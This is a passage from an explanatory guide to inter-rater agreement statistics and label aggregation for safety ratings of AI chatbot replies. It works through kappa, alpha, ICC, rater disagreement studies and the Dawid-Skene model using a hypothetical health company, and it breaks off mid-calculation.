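Cohen's kappa works for only two raters. Fleiss's kappa, from 1971, extends the idea to three or more by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If three raters agree on a reply, all three pairs match, and if they split two to one, only one pair in three does. Suppose three raters label 1,000 replies. All three mark 15 replies "unsafe" and 925 "acceptable". Two raters mark another 15 "unsafe", and only one rater marks the last 45 "unsafe". The average agreement is (940 + 60 × 1/3) / 1,000 = 96%. Since 120 of the 3,000 labels are "unsafe", or 4%, chance agreement is 92.32% and Fleiss's kappa is again 0.48. The usual formula requires the same number of labels for every reply.

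Large projects seldom meet that requirement, because raters leave or skip items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, recommends Krippendorff's alpha for such data. It can handle any number of raters and missing labels, and starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o measures how much the raters actually disagreed, and D_e how much they would have disagreed by chance. For the two raters of the ordinary sample, alpha is 1 − 0.04 / 0.0768, or 0.48, apart from a tiny correction for sample size. Alpha cannot correct for raters who skip the hardest replies.

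Alpha also suits ordered categories, because researchers can decide how much each disagreement counts. A common rule weights a disagreement by the square of the number of steps between the two labels. If raters choose between "acceptable", "minor risk" and "severe risk", a disagreement between "acceptable" and "severe risk" counts four times as much as one between "minor risk" and "severe risk". Weighted kappa can weight disagreements in the same way for two raters.

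When raters give numerical scores, James recommends the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items and how much from the raters. Suppose clinicians score replies from 0 to 100. The variance is 300 between replies, 100 between strict and lenient clinicians, and 100 from everything else:

ICC for one clinician = 300 / (300 + 100 + 100) = 0.60

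ICC for the average of three = 300 / (300 + 200 / 3) = 0.82

Both figures describe the same clinicians, so the company has to specify in any report whether a figure is for one clinician's score or an average. It also has to decide whether differences in strictness between clinicians matter. If it only needs to rank replies and the same clinicians score every reply, it can leave out the variance between clinicians, which raises the one-clinician figure to 0.75. An ordinary correlation also ignores differences in strictness. If one clinician always scores replies exactly 20 points lower than another, their scores are perfectly correlated, but they would give very different counts of replies scoring below 50.

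### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers often describe kappa with words from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch:

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch admitted that these bands were arbitrary but thought them a useful guide, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Zhao and colleagues mention that some authorities on reliability recommend minimums of 0.67 and 0.80, and James notes that medical researchers often want an ICC above 0.75.

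None of these numbers accounts for prevalence or the consequences of a wrong label, and numbers meant for one statistic can't be applied to another. Vach and Gerke and the review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* both reject the common practice of applying Landis and Koch's words to AC1. With those words, the two raters of the ordinary sample would have "moderate" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

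The same kappa could be good enough for one purpose and useless for another, so the company would do better to ask what its decision requires. Suppose raters A and B both report that 4% of replies are unsafe, but agree on only half of the replies they flag. If the company wants only a rough overall rate, their disagreement may matter little, provided they don't share the same errors. If it wants to find the unsafe replies and fix them, the two raters would give it substantially different lists.

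### Confidence intervals and separate results for each class

An agreement statistic from a sample is an estimate, so James calls for reporting each one with a confidence interval, which gives a range of plausible values. For the ordinary sample, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.34 to 0.62. The interval is wide even with 1,000 replies because kappa depends mostly on the 60 that at least one rater marked unsafe. With 200 replies in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.17 to 0.79, which covers nearly all of Landis and Koch's scale. With 1,000 replies from the hand-picked set, it would run from 0.90 to 0.94.

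The company can calculate such an interval by bootstrapping. A computer draws 1,000 replies at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and calculates kappa for them. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw has to keep all the labels for one reply together, because they are not independent. Çetin and Danış, whose physicians answered ten questions about each patient, drew whole patients for this reason. The company could use a formula instead, but Gwet shows in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the standard variance formula for Fleiss's kappa, which the program SPSS has used, is not valid for confidence intervals.

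A single figure also doesn't show which labels cause the disagreement. James advises researchers to look for patterns across classes and subgroups. For the ordinary sample, this means reporting 50% agreement on "unsafe" and 98% on "acceptable", ideally with the four counts from the table so that readers can calculate other statistics. The company could also report agreement separately for advice about infants, or for each kind of danger on its form.

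Unused categories can inflate an overall agreement figure. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three annotators marked four news sentences for 31 kinds of bias, and AC1 over all 31 was 0.90. But the annotators never used 20 of the categories, and each of those counted as agreement. Without them, AC1 fell to 0.65, while the pooled version of kappa was 0.23 both times. Four sentences are far too few to judge the annotators, but the same arithmetic applies to any long checklist, so the health company could raise its raters' AC1 by adding boxes for dangers that never occur.

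Results for each question can also show which questions need fixing. In the catheter audit, one physician decided that 44 patients needed a catheter because of nerve damage affecting the bladder, and another decided that none did. Defining that one item more clearly might improve the audit more than general training would. Kappa measures only how much raters disagree, so finding out why they disagree on such items requires a separate investigation.

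### When agreement hides different definitions

A high kappa with a narrow interval is evidence of reliability but not of validity, because two teams can each agree closely among themselves while using different definitions.

In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) tested how this can happen among researchers who are trying to do good work. Twelve of the paper's co-authors formed six pairs, each standing in for a research group. Each pair rated chatbot replies to everyday conversations for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness, on a scale from 1 to 5. All the pairs started with the same deliberately vague one-sentence definition of each quality.

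The two researchers in each group scored 50 replies separately, calculated a weighted kappa, and then discussed their differences for up to half an hour. The target was an average kappa of 0.7 across the three qualities. Groups 1 and 2 had to rescore the same 50 replies, in a new order, until they reached the target, and then do the same with 50 new ones. Both groups succeeded. Groups 3 to 6 moved on to new replies after each discussion, and none reached the target in five rounds. Finally, each researcher scored 400 more replies, and each group wrote a guideline.

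The title compares the groups to countries whose courts build up different laws from precedent. Each pair made its own rules for hard cases, and the rules diverged. Group 1 scored information content by how specific a reply was, while Group 2 looked at its length and whether its facts were correct. For humanlikeness, Groups 3 and 6 judged the reply alone, but Groups 4 and 5 also considered the conversation before it and marked down replies that repeated it. The larger version of the chatbot BlenderBot 2 averaged 4.61 for humanlikeness in Group 3's data and 2.42 in Group 4's. The ranking of chatbots also changed, with BlenderBot 2 scoring well above a version of another chatbot, Plato 2, in Group 3's data and slightly below it in Group 4's.

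Lee and colleagues then asked crowd workers to score the same 400 replies, each following one group's guideline. They accepted only workers whose average kappa with the researchers was above 0.7 in a trial. The workers' kappas with each other were much lower:

| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both used Group 1's guideline | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
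| Both used Group 2's guideline | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One used Group 1's, the other Group 2's | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Both used the same guideline, Groups 3–6 (average) | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Each used a different guideline, Groups 3–6 (average) | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Workers usually agreed more when they shared a guideline, especially about humanlikeness. The difference was small for appropriateness, which all six groups had understood as whether the reply made sense in the conversation. Group 1's two researchers had reached the target, but workers using their written guideline barely agreed about information content. Evidently, much of what the pair had settled in discussion was either missing from the guideline or unclear to anyone else.

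The experiment used only twelve researchers and deliberately loose definitions, so it probably exaggerates how far careful teams would diverge. But the health company faces the same risk. If one team used the possible-harm definition of "unsafe" and another the known-facts definition, raters within each team could agree with a kappa of 0.9, and neither team would see that their unsafe rates differed. To check for this, the company can give its written definition to a second team that has never spoken to the first, let that team work out its own guideline, and compare the two teams' labels on the same 200 replies.

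## Why raters disagree and where they err

Suppose the two teams give different labels to 30 of the 200 replies. The company needs to know why before it changes anything. More training can correct a misread guideline, but it won't help raters judge a dose for a child whose age nobody mentioned. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators. It also separates systematic variation, which follows a pattern, from random variation.

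### Six causes and how to tell them apart

For practical purposes the company can divide these sources into six causes, because each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | Example | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater reads "15 mg" as "1.5 mg" | Show the rater the reply again without mentioning the dispute | Correct the label |
| Unclear guideline | Raters split over whether a warning in the last line is prominent enough | Ask each rater which rule they applied, and look for the same split on similar replies | Add a rule and a borderline example, then relabel the affected replies |
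| Missing context | A parent asks about a dose but gives no age or weight | Add the missing fact and see whether the labels converge | Supply the fact, or state in the guideline what raters should assume |
| More than one right answer | Some doctors would test a three-day sore throat now, others would wait | Let experts discuss the reply, and see whether both sides still have good reasons | Accept both labels, or record how many raters chose each |
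| Lasting difference between raters | One physician flags every reply that doesn't recommend an appointment | Compare raters' unsafe rates on the same replies | Retrain the rater if this is a mistake; if it is a reasonable view, balance the panel |
| One rater's variation over time | A physician marks a reply unsafe in March and acceptable in May | Repeat a sample of replies weeks later, unmarked | Collect more labels per reply |

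One dispute can have several causes. For example, a vague guideline gives strict and lenient raters more room to differ. The easiest check is to show the disputed replies to the same raters again, but some disputes will disappear by chance, because a rater who wavers between two labels will sometimes choose the other one. The company should therefore show them the undisputed replies again too. If 10 of the 30 disputes disappear but 10 new ones appear among the other 170 replies, rereading has not reduced the number of disputes.

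Raters' mistakes may explain only a small part of their disagreement about which reply they prefer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections in which several people had compared pairs of chatbot replies. People disagreed about the better reply in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, sometimes several for one pair. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of sampled disputes in the first collection and 44% in the second. Prompts with more than one reasonable reading contributed to about a fifth in both. Factual or other errors in the replies, which some raters may have missed or minded less than others, contributed to 14% in the first and 24% in the second.

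The researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the raters, and agreed only moderately with each other (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Personal taste also affects how raters answer a question about preference. The health company instead asks whether a reply could cause serious harm, so it should expect fewer disputes about length and more about facts.

### When raters disagree with themselves

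Raters disagree partly because each rater is inconsistent over time. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had people score ambiguous photographs and then rescore some of them five months later. Their new scores had a correlation of 0.788 with their old ones, compared with 0.673 between different people. Much of the variation was present even when the same person scored a photograph twice.

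Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for the same problem in ratings collected to train chatbots. In one dataset, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items where the same person had rated both. In 136 pairs, about 20%, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Of these, 44 involved exactly the same prompt and reply. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

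Ghafouri and colleagues think this person had no opinion about the greeting and gave a number because the form required one. Political scientists have called such answers non-attitudes since the 1960s. In another case, one person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. The reply is balanced but also evasive, and the person may have noticed a different quality each time. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as similar to the Kanye West case, although they had to guess the raters' reasons from the content. They reject inattention as the explanation because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

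Rewording an item can expose the same instability. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were. Two requests used different technical language to ask how to raise a nuclear reactor's power while disabling its protections. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. With so few pairs, that percentage could be quite different for other requests.

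The errors did not cancel out in this dataset. The less consistent half of the raters gave requests harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half did, and leaving out the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right, because someone who scores almost everything near 100 will look both strict and consistent.

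A health company can use the same two checks, repeating some replies and rewording others. Neither check would catch a rater who misunderstands "unsafe" the same way every time.

### How physicians disagreed on HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas, who reported the 22.5% disagreement among physicians on HealthBench cited earlier, also looked for its causes. They analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement records whether one reply met one criterion. The judgements covered 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is one combination of conversation, reply and criterion.

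If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance of the labels measures how much they differ from one another. Borgohain and Mariathas divided it as follows:

| Source | Share of label variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient than others on all cases |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Replies meet some criteria more often than others |
| Left over | 81.8% | Everything else |

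Differences in how strictly physicians mark explain very little of their disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the dispute rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Criteria mattered more for whether a reply passed, but they explained just 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed about it. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a significant difference in dispute rates. A statistical model given the length of the reply, the wording of the criterion and similar features could barely predict disputes, scoring 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

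The clearest result concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted many of the HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which allowed a comparison across 8,526 cases:

| Kind of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with a dispute |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

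Missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds of a dispute 2.55 times. Raters disputed 28% of conversations with these problems and 13.2% of those without uncertainty, so the odds (the disputed share divided by the undisputed share) were 0.39 and 0.15. For genuine medical uncertainty the odds ratio was 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.25, so there was no sign of an effect, although a small one is possible. Perhaps physicians find it easy to agree that a reply should admit what medicine doesn't know.

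For the health company, this is a reason to give raters the user's age, medicines and earlier messages whenever it has them. Doing so is unlikely to remove most disputes, because the kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison was also observational. Disputes were most common, at 30%, for criteria about whether the assistant sought more context. Such criteria may be hard to judge, and they probably apply most often to conversations that lack context.

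### What the leftover can and cannot mean

The statistical model had no term for the case itself, so the unexplained 81.8% includes differences that physicians agreed on, such as one reply telling the user to call an ambulance and another failing to. The figure is therefore not a measure of unavoidable disagreement.

The published figures allow a rough split of the leftover variance. If two physicians disagree about a case, their labels have a variance of 0.5, and if they agree, the variance is 0. They disagreed about 22% of the time, which gives an average of 0.11, or 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for general leniency leaves nearly 59% for disagreement specific to the case. The other 23 points or so of the leftover variance come from differences between cases that physicians agreed on.

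The 59% could come from physicians holding steady but conflicting opinions about particular replies, or from individual physicians being inconsistent, so that each might answer differently next week. Borgohain and Mariathas can't separate the two, since no physician judged the same case twice. They cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who saw the same slide again repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time for one borderline condition, so inconsistency could account for much of the 59%.

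Having so few raters per case causes a further problem. The median was two, and 94.1% of cases had exactly two. When two physicians disagree, nobody can tell whether the profession is evenly split or one of them is in a small minority. Two invented extremes would both produce roughly the observed dispute rate:

- **A few dissenters everywhere:** on every case, 13% of physicians would disagree with the rest. Two physicians chosen at random would then disagree 2 × 0.87 × 0.13, or about 23%, of the time.
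- **Deep division on some cases:** physicians would split evenly on 45% of cases and agree completely on the others. Two would then disagree 0.45 × 0.5, or 22.5%, of the time.

In the first situation, a large enough panel could find a clear majority on every case, whereas nearly half the cases in the second have no majority. The company could learn which is closer to the truth for its own replies by having ten physicians rate each of 100 randomly chosen replies, then having the same physicians rate some of them again a month later.

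### Differences between groups of raters

Differences in general strictness explained little of the disagreement among HealthBench's physicians, but they share a profession and were checking narrow criteria. Raters' backgrounds can matter more for broader questions about safety. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of ratings built to study this. DICES stands for Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety.

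The smaller of the DICES dataset's two parts contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of age and racial group. Every rater judged every conversation on 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "unsafe" to any question, their overall verdict on that conversation was "unsafe". They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 raters and 36,400 overall verdicts. About 60% of these were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

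In one conversation, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replies cheerfully that it will wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

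Homan and colleagues combined both parts of DICES, with 252 raters in India and the United States and 1,340 conversations, to see whether such differences were general. Their statistical model allowed for some raters being stricter and some conversations being worse. Neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference to how often raters chose "unsafe", but combinations of the two did. They estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to see a problem.

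In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) tested whether the 104 American raters agreed more with members of their own demographic group than with everyone else. Agreement within groups, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.073 among Asian women, 0.218 among White men and 0.238 among Latine women. White men agreed with one another 1.26 times as much as with other raters, partly because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". To check whether such figures could arise by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic details among the raters and counted how often the random groups gave results at least as extreme.

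These results show that the make-up of a panel can matter, but they are weak evidence about any particular group. Only nine raters were White men and only nine were Asian women. After Prabhakaran and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, only two of their main results for DICES remained significant: the ratio for White men and the level of agreement between Latine women and everyone else. Agreement was also low within every group, so a rater's race and gender do little to predict how that person will label a given conversation. The relevant groups also change with the task, as the same method showed differences by region and age on social-media posts rated for offensiveness.

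### Noise or information?

Researchers have long treated disagreement as a fault in the data. Kraus and Kroll define noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label. A majority vote is one way to remove this noise, but the approach assumes that the item has a true label.

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged that assumption in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015). As Borgohain and Mariathas summarise the argument, disagreement also comes from ambiguous content, underspecified guidelines and differences between annotators, so it can be informative about all three. Valerio Basile and colleagues argued in 2021 that evaluations should model disagreement instead of forcing a consensus, and Barbara Plank argued in 2022 that variation in human labels is a property of the tasks. This view has become more common. For example, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues call disagreement "signal to model" in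 *STABLEVAL* (2026), although their method still assumes that every item has one hidden level of correctness.

The conversation about the lynching tree shows how a majority vote can leave out some raters' views. Of the 104 raters, 61 called it unsafe, a majority of the full panel. A panel of only the White raters would not have had a majority for that verdict, and the final label would not have reflected the view that the conversation was unsafe.

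Defenders of a single answer can reply that much disagreement doesn't reflect views worth keeping. The person who scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 was scoring inconsistently, not expressing three perspectives. And if one physician in five overlooks a lethal dose, reporting the reply as "80% unsafe" presents that mistake as a difference of opinion. The HealthBench results partly support this argument, since disagreement rose where information was missing but not where the medicine was uncertain.

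Others reply that somebody still has to choose whose label counts as true. In DICES, a safety expert's label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of conversations. The expert may have noticed dangers that most raters missed, but may also have applied the rules of their own team, which writes safety guidelines for a technology company. We can't tell from the numbers alone which explanation is right.

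Both camps accept that there is more than one kind of disagreement. Kraus and Kroll want to fix disputes that come from mistakes or bad instructions and keep those that come from people's beliefs and experiences. Prabhakaran and colleagues admit that their method finds systematic differences but doesn't show which are worth preserving. The most sensible way to divide disagreements is by the type of question. Whether a dose could kill a baby doesn't depend on who is asked, so the company should investigate disputes about it until it finds the mistake or the missing fact. If raters disagree about whether a reply about contraception is disrespectful, the split is a result, because the answer depends partly on who reads the reply. In either case the company should store every individual label and calculate any majority from those, since a majority alone doesn't show how the raters split.

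### Errors that raters share

So far, this section has started from visible disagreements between raters. When all the raters make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to investigate, and agreement statistics improve.

A confident tone can cause such mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowd workers marked the errors in the replies, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves. Leaving out replies in which the model refused to answer, the share with a factual error was:

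| Style of reply | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in exactly the wrong order. The cautious replies had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but workers were also much better at noticing the errors in them. The instructions told workers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The models are now very old, and the exact rates are uncertain because the researchers checked at most about 60 replies in each style and knew what they were testing. Even so, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to dismiss.

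The usual quality checks would not have exposed this. In a similar experiment for the same paper, workers correctly marked down replies to the wrong question more than 97% of the time, and their agreement on factual errors (AC1) was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues considered good. Yet the workers shared another error. They were more likely to call these replies factually wrong, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A bad first impression apparently affected their ratings of qualities they should have judged separately.

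Length has a similar influence. Hosking and colleagues found that people gave longer replies higher scores until repetition became a problem. The disputes in *Diverging Preferences* show that raters don't all want the same length, but a shared leaning towards longer replies can still decide which system wins. Long replies also give raters more to skip. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which recorded how people read pairs of replies before choosing one, found no link between reading less of a reply and disagreeing more. Raters who all skim the end of a reply may therefore agree with each other and miss the same danger. The paper suggests asking raters comprehension questions about the later part of a reply. It also found that people were more likely to reread the reply they chose than the one they rejected, perhaps to confirm their choice.

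The order in which raters see replies can also affect their judgments. A mediocre reply can look safe straight after a terrible one, and in a comparison raters may favour whichever reply they read first. Suppose that raters prefer the new version of the assistant 58% of the time when it appears first and 46% when it appears second. The average is 52%, but a company that always showed the new version first would report 58%. Showing each version first half the time removes this bias from the average, and giving each rater a different random order does the same for replies rated singly. The order of questions can also affect scores. In Hosking and colleagues' data, people who had just checked a reply for a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely.

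The company can check whether style biases the raters by using the earlier test of discriminant validity again, this time comparing the labels for confident and hesitant versions of the same advice. Asking raters to list and check each medical claim before giving a verdict should reduce this bias, although it takes longer.

### Rare dangers

People also tend to miss things they seldom find. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mainly with images, such as X-rays of luggage. When few bags contain a weapon, people miss a larger share of the weapons. They learn that a bag is nearly always safe, so they stop searching sooner or need stronger evidence before raising an alarm. The size of the effect is less clear for people reading health advice, but the conditions are similar, since they read hours of acceptable replies with an occasional dangerous one.

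Measuring agreement doesn't reveal these misses. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are unsafe and two raters both flag only the same six. Their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but they report an unsafe rate of 0.6% when the true rate is 1%. DICES shows a related problem, even though unsafe conversations were common there. In 30% of all conversations, the expert said "unsafe" and the raters' majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%.

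Raters may therefore do better on a qualification test than in real work. In the test described earlier, half of the replies were unsafe, so candidates expected to find problems. The same people may catch a smaller share of the unsafe replies when only one reply in a hundred is unsafe.

The company can measure how often raters catch dangerous replies by hiding known ones among ordinary replies. The hidden replies should be real failures that its physician panel has found, and few enough that danger still feels rare. If the company hides 50 among 5,000 ordinary replies and raters catch 30, their sensitivity is about 60%, with a 95% interval from 46% to 72%. It can also have a second group of raters read a batch in which suspicious replies are common, to catch more of the real dangers.

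## Combining labels and deciding how many to collect

When two raters mark a reply unsafe and a third marks it acceptable, the company needs a rule for deciding which verdict to record. The rule also affects how many labels are worth paying for, since some uses need only one label per reply and others need dozens.

### Voting and adjudication

Suppose three raters are each right about 80% of replies, and their mistakes are independent, so one rater's mistake makes the others no more likely to be wrong. A majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

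0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6%

Five such raters would give a majority that is right 94.2% of the time. But if the three raters always make the same mistakes, their majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one rater. Most panels probably fall in between. Suppose a confident tone fools all three on 10% of replies and their other mistakes are independent. Each rater is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is now right only 86.9% of the time, and adding similar raters could never raise that above 90%. Any two of them would agree on 82% of replies, compared with 68% if all their mistakes were independent, so the shared errors would make the labels look more reliable even though the majority is less accurate.

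Voting can make labels less accurate on replies that are hard to judge. If each rater has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle drug interaction, a majority of three will flag it only 35% of the time.

The company also has to consider which mistakes matter. Suppose 40 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, each rater has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, and errors are independent. The table shows what to expect from five rules:

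| Rule | Unsafe replies caught (of 40) | False alarms (of 960) |
|---|---|---|
| Use one rater | 32 | 48 |
| Flag a reply if any of three raters does | 40 | 137 |
| Flag it if at least two do | 36 | 7 |
| Flag it only if all three do | 20 | 0 |
| Have a senior physician settle every split | 40 | 0 |

A company that wants to find and fix dangerous replies may prefer the second rule to a majority vote, despite the false alarms. Adjudication, in the last row, looks best because the table assumes that the physician is always right. The physician would have to read the 156 replies on which the raters disagreed. The physician never sees a mistake that all three raters make, so adjudication is also much weaker when raters share errors.

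### Weights and whole distributions

A simple vote counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. If a physician is right 95% of the time and two lay raters are each right 70% of the time, a majority of the three is right only 88.9% of the time, so the company would do better to use the physician's label alone. It can instead weight each vote by the logarithm of the rater's odds of being right, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the best weight when errors are independent and both labels are equally likely beforehand. The physician's weight is then 2.94 and each lay rater's is 0.85, so it takes four lay raters who agree to outvote the physician.

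The company could estimate these accuracies from hidden items with known answers. But a single weight ignores the direction of a rater's errors. A strict rater who flags every dangerous reply and many harmless ones has low accuracy, yet an "acceptable" rating from that person is strong evidence that a reply is safe. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, likewise point out that biased annotators can be inaccurate and still provide a great deal of information.

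All these methods produce one verdict per reply. When disagreement among raters is itself a result, the company can instead report the share of raters who chose each label. Korn and Welty (2026) report in *Building better AI benchmarks* that this often takes more than ten raters per item. If 30% of people would call a reply disrespectful, the measured share will typically be off by about 14 percentage points with ten raters and about 5 with 100.

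### The Dawid–Skene model

The company may not have enough items with known answers to measure each rater's errors. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate them from the labels alone. They were working on patient records, in which several doctors may record different answers about the same patient. Applied to the health assistant, the method works like this:

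1. Guess the true labels. A natural starting point is the share of raters who marked each reply unsafe, so a two-to-one vote for "unsafe" gives a probability of 67%.
2. Estimate the prevalence and each rater's sensitivity and specificity, treating the guesses as the truth. A reply with a probability of 67% counts as two-thirds of an unsafe reply and one-third of an acceptable one.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each reply is unsafe.
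4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose step 2 has given a prevalence of 4%, and a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95 for every rater. Two raters have marked a reply "unsafe" and one has marked it "acceptable". Step 3 works out how probable that combination is under each possible truth:

If the reply is unsafe: 0.04 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.00512

If the reply is acceptable: 0.96 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.00228

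Probability that it is unsafe = 0.00512 / (0.00512 + 0.00228) = 0.69

In the next round, the model counts 0.69 of a missed danger against the rater who said "acceptable" and 0.31 of a false alarm against each of the other two. If all three had said "unsafe", the probability that the reply is unsafe would be 99%, and if only one had, it would be 3%. The probability also depends heavily on how common unsafe replies are. If only 1% of replies were unsafe, the same two-to-one vote would give a probability of 35%, and the model would label the reply acceptable despite the majority vote.

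Differences in skill can also overturn a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two fairly unreliable annotators choose a category that applies to 20% of items, a more reliable one chooses the other category, and the majority has only an 11% chance of being right. They also applied the model to crowd workers' labels for the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 labels per sentence. The model labelled most sentences with high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and the labels cost less than half as much as the conventional method. But that certainty is the model's own estimate and depends on its assumptions being sound.

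### What the model assumes

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every item has one true label and that each rater's error rates stay the same across items with that label. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies independence as the key assumption, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one rater's answer carries no information about another's. It also warns that the quality of the solution is hard to guarantee, because the repeated steps used to fit the model can stop at a solution that isn't the best.

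Most raters must also do better than chance. The model would fit the labels equally well if "unsafe" and "acceptable" swapped meanings, so the method can't distinguish a panel of good raters from one that is consistently wrong.

Estimating both the prevalence and the raters' error rates from yes-or-no labels alone takes at least three raters. With two raters, the model has five unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates per rater), but the shares of the four possible label combinations supply only three independent numbers. Three raters supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which leaves none to test the model's assumptions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two AI classifiers to combine, so it used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates. It still assumed that the classifiers' errors were independent, which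 is doubtful for two language models that may have learned from similar text.

The method can fail when raters share a bias. Suppose all three raters in the earlier example mistake a confident but dangerous reply for a safe one. The model then puts the chance that the reply is unsafe at 0.04%. If a physician with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99 correctly flags the reply, that probability rises but stays below 4%. If the physician keeps catching dangers that the others miss, the model will treat those catches as false alarms and lower its next estimate of the physician's specificity. Passonneau and Carpenter saw conditions that could lead to this in an earlier project, where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names.

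An extension called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, drops the assumption that all items are equally hard. It gives each rater an ability α and each item an ease β:

P(rater labels the item correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but only half the time on an item with an ease of 0. Accounting for ease helps when hard replies make raters guess, but not when a reply misleads everyone in the same direction, because unanimous labels make the reply look easy. The physicians can still find such errors by checking a random sample of the replies that nobody flagged.

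### More items or more labels per item?

Collecting three labels per item is largely a habit. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that 57% of the human-rating experiments they examined in papers from a 2019 language-technology conference used three labels per item. According to Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, the convention of three to five labels comes from research on machine learning in general, not on evaluation.

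Suppose clinicians score replies from 0 (safe) to 1 (dangerous), and the company wants the average. With N items and K labels on each, the variance of the average is:

variance = σ²_item / N + σ²_residual / (N × K)

Here σ²_item is the variance of the items' true scores, and σ²_residual is the variance of individual labels around them. Extra labels on the same items reduce only the second term. Let the two variances be 0.03 and 0.15, and let the company have money for 3,000 labels. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance and shows how far the average will typically be from the truth, is:

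One label on each of 3,000 items: √(0.03 / 3,000 + 0.15 / 3,000) = 0.0077
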